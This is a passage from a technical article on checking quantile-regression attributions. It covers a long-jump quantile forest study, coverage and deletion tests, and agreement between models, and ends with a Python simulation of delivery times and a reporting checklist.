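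With 10,000 training cases, the square root is 100, but practitioners often let each tree use a large part of the data because this makes predictions more accurate. Using small subsamples does not always solve the problem, because the theorem also sets a lower limit on their growth. This limit rises with the number of features, so in some problems no subsample size meets both conditions.

Nakamura and Shiraishi derive a formula for the bias, so an analyst could estimate the bias and subtract it. This requires the density at the quantile, which is difficult to estimate in the tails, and they have not tried the correction on data. Their theorems apply only to forests, but the term ½ · f · v² applies to any model. A small difference in loss between two separately trained deep networks may therefore reflect differences in how well they were trained rather than the missing feature.

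### Long jumps at the 90% level

Gan, Clémençon and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Impact Analysis on Top Long-Jump Performances with Quantile Random Forest*, used the average size of SHAP values to study what makes an elite long jump. Their data are 35 jumps by men and 33 by women from the finals of three World Championships, with 45 measurements such as running speeds and joint angles. They estimated the missing measurements, selected 19 features for the men and 10 for the women, and trained a quantile regression forest at τ = 0.9 for each group.

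For the men, speed in the last step before take-off had the largest average attribution, at 7.1 centimetres. The knee angle of the take-off leg when the foot touches the board ranked second, and the predicted distance rose abruptly at about 169°. For the women, the speeds in the last three steps ranked highest, at about 1.8 centimetres each, and changes in step length and the landing position also ranked high. Gan and colleagues conclude that take-off technique matters more for men, and approach and landing technique more for women.

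The forests predicted better than a constant would. If the distances are roughly normally distributed, predicting the same 0.9-quantile for every jump would give an expected pinball loss of about 0.046 for the men and 0.042 for the women. In cross-validation the forests reached 0.029 and 0.033. The forests' losses are probably optimistic, because Gan and colleagues used the same jumps to select the features and settings, and the sample was too small to set aside a test set. They also cite the close match between predicted and actual distances for the best jumps as a sign of accuracy, but this is weak evidence because the forests were trained on those jumps and a 0.9-quantile should exceed most outcomes.

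The importance of speed is credible because it agrees with the physics of jumping and with earlier studies. The order of the other features is much less certain. For the men, 43% of the speeds in the second- and third-last steps and 23% of the knee angles were missing. Values estimated from other measurements partly repeat the information in those measurements. The threshold of 169° is almost exactly the men's average knee angle of 169.3°. Shallow trees produce abrupt steps even when the true relationship is gradual, and with so few jumps, a split near the middle of the data is the easiest to make.

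The results for men and women are also hard to compare because their forests were set up differently. The knee angle at take-off was not among the 10 features selected for the women, so it could not receive any importance in their forest. The women's forest considered only one randomly chosen feature at each split, while the men's considered up to six. This spreads the splits over more features, which could by itself make speed look less dominant for the women.

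Even with perfect data, the ranking would not show what distinguishes the top 10% of jumps. For any jump, even one with a slow run-up, the forest estimates the distance that one in ten jumps with the same measurements would exceed. The average covers all 35 or 33 jumps, most of which were not among the best. Gan and colleagues did not report a ranking for the median, so it is unclear whether any feature matters more at the 90% level than at the median.

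Their separate explanations of the best jumps are more relevant to the question. In the best men's jump, the speeds in the last three steps ranked first to third and the knee angle fourth. Averaging such explanations over the jumps with the highest predictions would follow the approach of Merz and colleagues, but the top tenth of each group contains only three or four jumps.

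## Checking whether the attributions can be trusted

An attribution can mislead because the network has learned the wrong quantile or because the attribution method misdescribes the network. It makes sense to test the network first, since even a faithful explanation of a wrong 90th percentile misrepresents the deliveries.

### Coverage, overall and within groups

The basic test uses orders held out from training. For each quantile level, the analyst calculates the share of these orders that took no longer than predicted. At τ = 0.9, the share should be close to 90%. For latent scores, this test requires a rescaling that already uses the hidden outcomes. With 100 orders, the standard error of the share is 3 percentage points, and reducing it to 1 point takes 900 orders. Extreme levels need more orders. At τ = 0.99, if a head covers only 97% of orders, about a fifth of samples of 100 will contain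 at most one order that took longer than predicted, and the head will look well calibrated.

Overall coverage is a weak test even with plenty of data. A head that outputs the marginal 0.9-quantile of 55.2 minutes for every order passes it without using any input. A more realistic example is a network that has learned the effect of distance but not of traffic, and predicts 34.7 minutes for short trips and 58.7 minutes for long ones.

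| Held-out orders | Coverage of the correct 0.9 head | Coverage of the head that ignores traffic |
|---|---|---|
| All | 90% | 90% |
| Short trips | 90% | 90% |
| Long trips | 90% | 90% |
| Light traffic | 90% | 100% |
| Heavy traffic | 90% | 80% |

SHAP gives traffic an attribution of zero for every order under the second head. This describes the network correctly, but a dispatcher would conclude that traffic has no effect on the slowest deliveries, when traffic adds 7.69 minutes to their 0.9-quantile.

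*Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways to find such faults in prediction sets. All outcomes up to a predicted quantile form such a set. The most common measure, the coverage gap, is the average absolute difference between each group's coverage and the target. For the head that ignores traffic, the gap is 10 points if the analyst groups orders by traffic and zero if by distance. The measure also requires many cases per group, because with 100 orders in each, even a perfect 0.9 head would have an average gap of about 2.4 points by chance.

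Their own test trains a classifier to predict, from the inputs, whether an outcome will fall inside the set, so the analyst doesn't have to choose groups. If coverage is 90% everywhere, no classifier can do better than always predicting 0.9. For the head that ignores traffic, that constant prediction has an average squared error of 0.09, but a classifier that predicts 1.0 in light traffic and 0.8 in heavy traffic has an error of 0.08. The difference of 0.01 is the average squared deviation from the target coverage. The classifier has to be tested on cases it wasn't trained on, or overfitting will look like a fault in the network. A poor classifier can miss a fault, so the test gives a lower bound on the deviation.

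Grouping by predicted spread is a simpler option. *Conditioning Tree-Based Diffusions and Flows for Probabilistic Tabular Regression* (2026) reports coverage for the 20% of cases with the widest predicted interquartile range. For two of the samplers tested, nominal 95% intervals contained only about 90% of the outcomes in that group.

These failures are common enough to make the test worthwhile. *Colorful Pinball* (2025) notes that ordinary training with the pinball loss has known limits in conditional coverage, and can miss even the overall target when there are many inputs. Adding a constant to every prediction can correct the overall share, but it doesn't change any of the attributions, including the zero for traffic.

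### Completeness, convergence and crossing

For integrated gradients, the next check compares the sum of the attributions with the difference between the network's outputs for the input and the baseline. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which describes a tool for inspecting weather-forecasting networks, reports this check for 50 forecasts with large errors. With four points along the path, the attributions recovered a median of 96% of the difference. The gap sometimes exceeded 5%, a limit proposed in earlier work, so the paper recommends eight points where the hardware allows.

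A percentage limit works badly when the prediction is close to the reference output. If the prediction for an order is only half a minute above the reference, a harmless gap of 0.1 minutes is 20% of that difference. A limit in minutes avoids this problem. *GNN-VIEW* also doubles the number of points and correlates the new attributions with the old ones, which tests the individual attributions as well as their sum.

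When Shapley values are computed from random feature orders, their sum can't be used to check whether they have converged. Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026) prove in *TempShap*, a study of time-series forecasters, that the attributions add up to the exact total however few orders the software samples, because the changes within each order already add up to it. The probability of exceeding 60 minutes is an extreme example, because it is negligible unless the distance is long and traffic is heavy. If the software samples only the order in which distance comes first, distance gets nothing and traffic gets all 15.9 percentage points. The total is right, but each feature should get 7.9 points.

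Here, adding the reverse order gives the exact answer. Zhao and colleagues show that one order and its reverse are enough whenever features interact only in pairs. For larger interactions, the analyst has to repeat the calculation with new random orders and see how much the attributions change. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, one pair of orders gave relative errors of 6% to 24% for five of the six nonlinear forecasters. For the sixth, which predicted exchange rates, the error was 175% with one pair and still 26% with 64 pairs.

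If the network has several heads, the analyst should also count how often they cross, both on real orders and on the artificial inputs that SHAP and integrated gradients feed to the network. A penalty on training cases may not have prevented crossing on artificial inputs such as the impossible 5-kilometre order in traffic of 0.5. If the software sorts the heads' outputs, frequent crossing on these inputs means that the attributions for one level partly describe another head.

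An attribution could pass all these checks and still have little to do with what the network learned. *GNN-VIEW* tests for this by replacing all the network's weights with random ones. As they should, the trained network's attributions differed more from those of the random networks than the random networks' attributions differed from one another. Sarpong and Commey call such tests necessary but not sufficient, and describe a second version that retrains the network on shuffled labels. For quantiles, the second version has a known answer. If the analyst shuffles the delivery times among the orders, the correct 0.9-quantile is 55.2 minutes for every order, so every attribution should be near zero. Any that are not show how large an attribution can get from noise alone.

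### Deletion tests for continuous outputs

A deletion test removes features in order of their attributions and watches the output. For a classifier, removing the strongest evidence for the predicted class should lower its probability, and a steep fall counts as success. A quantile has no preferred direction. For the short trip in heavy traffic, the 0.9-quantile is 38.25 minutes, and the attributions are −12.00 for distance and +3.84 for traffic. If removing a feature means averaging the predictions over its possible values, the test gives these results:

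| Removal order | Output after one removal | Absolute change | Output after both | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed: traffic, then distance | 34.41 | 3.84 | 46.41 | 8.16 |
| Absolute: distance, then traffic | 50.25 | 12.00 | 46.41 | 8.16 |

Distance clearly matters more, but only ranking by absolute value puts it first. The first order is still better by the classifier's standard because it makes the output fall. The second row also shows that the change in the output does not have to keep growing, even when the attributions are exact, because the two effects partly cancel.

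*BEExAI* (Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry, 2024) made this point with a benchmark of about 50 tabular datasets. For regression, it ranks features by absolute attribution and measures the absolute change in the prediction. On a dataset of diamond prices, ranking by signed attribution instead produced a curve with three phases. The measure fell while the test removed the largest positive contributions, hardly changed in the middle, and fell again at the end, when the test removed the largest negative ones. With absolute values, the most important features came first and had the largest effect.

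Their results also show how much the ranking of methods depends on the measure. For neural networks, sampled Shapley values ranked first on at least 59% of the datasets by each of four measures of faithfulness, and no other method ranked first on more than 12%. A fifth measure, infidelity, compares the change in output that the attributions predict for a perturbed input with the actual change. By that measure, plain saliency ranked first most often, on 45% of the datasets.

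More recent studies have refined the test. *GNN-VIEW* divides the absolute change by the standard deviation of the target, so that results for temperature and rainfall are comparable. It compares the attribution order with a random order and with an order based on the size of the inputs. It never removes the target's own previous value, because the network copies that value directly to the output and any method that ranked it first would look faithful. Beating a random order is easy. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) finds that its attributions beat a random order on 30 sales series with each of five random backgrounds, which rules out useless attributions but not mediocre ones. There is also no general passing score. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), a rank-correlation score for the faithfulness of SHAP averaged 0.63 on house prices and 0.29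 on wine quality, where random attributions would score about zero.

#### Changes in the loss

Some studies measure the drop in accuracy rather than the change in output. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) uses the root mean squared error for its regression tasks. A quantile head requires the pinball loss instead.

Tests of the output and tests of the loss can disagree. For the short trip in heavy traffic, a removal that raises the 0.9-quantile by 12 minutes increases the expected pinball loss by 0.83, but one that lowers it by 12 minutes increases the loss by 2.56. Both removals would count equally in a test of the output.

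The sign of an attribution is also meaningful when the explained quantity is a loss. Zhao and colleagues compute Shapley values for the squared error of a forecast, so a positive value means an input makes the forecast more accurate. Removing inputs in order of signed value takes out the helpful ones first and leaves the harmful ones in place. The researchers compared signed and absolute rankings with PAX-TS, a method based on small local perturbations, in 27 runs covering three datasets, three model types and three training seeds.

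| What replaces a removed value | Signed ranking beats PAX-TS | Absolute ranking beats PAX-TS |
|---|---|---|
| Its average in the training data | 24 of 27 | 16 of 27 |
| An estimate from the remaining values | 3 of 27 | 17 of 27 |

The Shapley values were computed with missing inputs set to their training averages, as in the first test, so that test suited them. Zhao and colleagues do not establish why the results reversed, but the reversal shows that a deletion result depends on the replacement rule as much as on the attributions. Sarpong and Commey warn that a change in the output may only reflect the network's behaviour on unrealistic inputs. Retraining after each removal avoids this problem but no longer tests the existing network.

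### Agreement between models

Another check is to train a second model on the same data and see whether it gives the same explanation. *On Pairwise Quantile Regression* makes this comparison for face recognition. A recognition system gives each pair of photographs a similarity score, and the models predict quantiles of that score from properties of the two images, such as the sum of their quality ratings or the difference in age. The data contain 125,052 genuine pairs, which show the same person, and 1,149,498 impostor pairs, which show different people. For genuine pairs, the study looks at low quantiles because a low score makes the system reject the right person.

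It trained a separate neural network for each quantile level and compared it with two tree-based models, LightGBM and gradient boosting. The table shows how much each model reduced the pinball loss compared with a constant prediction, and how closely its ranking of features by average absolute SHAP value matched the network's.

| Model, genuine pairs | Loss reduction, τ = 0.01 | Loss reduction, τ = 0.05 | Rank correlation with network, τ = 0.01 | Rank correlation with network, τ = 0.05 |
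|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 33.4% | 37.4% | – | – |
| LightGBM | 26.2% | 30.0% | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Gradient boosting | 25.2% | 31.3% | 0.18 | 0.23 |

The two tree models agreed much better with each other than with the network, with correlations of 0.58 at τ = 0.01 and 0.83 at τ = 0.05. On impostor pairs, the correlations were 0.21 to 0.36 between the network and the trees and 0.72 to 0.84 between the trees. The study attributes the low values to the network using the features differently, but still concludes that the models agree on the key ones. Age difference and total image quality did rank high in all three, but a correlation of 0.2 means that the rest of the ranking has little in common.

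Part of the disagreement could come from the explainer. SHAP software for trees can fill in unknown features from the tree's own branches, while software for networks usually draws them from a background dataset. Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement is informative about the model only if the methods use the same value function and reference. They advise checking these first, then the sampling error, before reporting a disagreement as real.

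Overlapping features are another likely cause. The face data include two age estimates, two indicators for glasses and several measures of image quality. In the delivery example, suppose one network uses the recorded distance and another uses the average of that distance and the one implied by the postcode. For the long trip in heavy traffic, the first network's SHAP values are 12 for distance, 0 for postcode and 3.84 for traffic, and the second's are 6, 6 and 3.84. Traffic ranks second in the first network and third in the second, even though their predictions are identical. To test for this, the analyst can add up the SHAP values of overlapping features for each case before taking absolute values. The total for distance and postcode is then 12 in both networks.

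The models may also have learned different functions. The network reduced the loss by 6 to 8 points more than the trees did, and a difference of this size can affect the attributions. In the delivery example, the correct 0.9 head reduces the loss by 56% and the head that ignores traffic reduces it by 44%, but traffic's attribution is 3.84 for the first and zero for the second. The tree models also agreed less at τ = 0.01 than at τ = 0.05, which suggests a difference in the fitted functions, since the features were the same at both levels. Only about 1,250 genuine pairs lie below the 0.01-quantile, compared with 6,250 below the 0.05-quantile, so there is less data to determine the fit at τ = 0.01.

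The published correlations are not enough to separate these causes of disagreement between the network and the trees. Retraining the same network with several random seeds would help, because the explainer and the features stay fixed. If the feature rankings from those runs correlate with each other at only 0.4, a correlation of 0.2 with a different kind of model would not be surprising.

### A simulation with known attributions

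We can try the checks on the delivery example, where we know the right answer. This Python program generates 80,000 orders, fits a 0.9-quantile head with and without traffic, and prints the coverage and the SHAP values for the long trip in heavy traffic.

```python
import numpy as np

rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
n = 80_000
dist = rng.choice([2, 8], n)
traf = rng.choice([0, 1], n)
time = rng.normal(20 + 4 * dist, 2 + 6 * traf)
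train, test = slice(0, n // 2), slice(n // 2, n)

def fit(tau, use_traffic):        # put your own network here
    table = {}
    for d in (2, 8):
        for t in (0, 1):
            same = dist[train] == d
            if use_traffic:
                same = same & (traf[train] == t)
            table[d, t] = np.quantile(time[train][same], tau)
    return lambda d, t: table[d, t]

def shap(q, d, t):
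    none = np.mean([q(a, b) for a in (2, 8) for b in (0, 1)])
    only_d = np.mean([q(d, b) for b in (0, 1)])
    only_t = np.mean([q(a, t) for a in (2, 8)])
    both = q(d, t)
    return ((only_d - none + both - only_t) / 2,
            (only_t - none + both - only_d) / 2)

for use_traffic in (True, False):
    q = fit(0.9, use_traffic)
    pred = np.array([q(d, t) for d, t in zip(dist[test], traf[test])])
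    ok = time[test] <= pred
    print("coverage: all, light, heavy", ok.mean(),
          ok[traf[test] == 0].mean(), ok[traf[test] == 1].mean())
    print("distance, traffic", shap(q, 8, 1))
```

With only four kinds of order, the sample quantile of each kind minimises the pinball loss, so the program does not need a network. Its first head should give attributions within about 0.2 minutes of 12.00 and 3.84. For the quantile-given-subset value function, the targets are 3.53 and 3.52. Replacing `fit` with a real network shows how much error training adds.

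The reader can then introduce faults deliberately. The table gives the exact values for the same order. The gap is the difference between the sum of the attributions and the change in the explained 0.9 head's output from its base value. The last column shows how much that output changes when the top-ranked feature is removed.

| Fault | Distance | Traffic | Coverage in heavy traffic | Gap (minutes) | Change after removal (minutes) |
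|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.00 | 3.84 | 90% | 0 | 12.00 |
| The network ignores traffic | 12.00 | 0 | **80%** | 0 | 12.00 |
| The analyst explains the median head by mistake | 12.00 | 0 | 90% | **3.84** | 12.00 |
| The analyst swaps the feature labels | 3.84 | 12.00 | 90% | 0 | **3.84** |

Each fault shows up in only one of the three checks. The second and third rows have identical attributions, but fixing one fault requires a better network and fixing the other requires correcting a line of code.

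### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for attribution studies in general. Adapted to a quantile, it comes down to the following:

- the quantile level, the scale of the output, and whether the software sorts or recalibrates the heads before the explanation
- the reference or background, with the average and spread of its predicted quantiles
- the value function or path, including how the method fills in unknown features
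- the number of path points or sampled orders, the random seeds, the remaining gap in the outcome's own units, and how much the attributions change when the number doubles
- coverage at the explained level, overall and in named groups, with the number of cases in each
- the deletion test, including the replacement values, the use of signed or absolute changes, and the control orders
- the agreement between attributions from retrained networks, before and after adding up overlapping features
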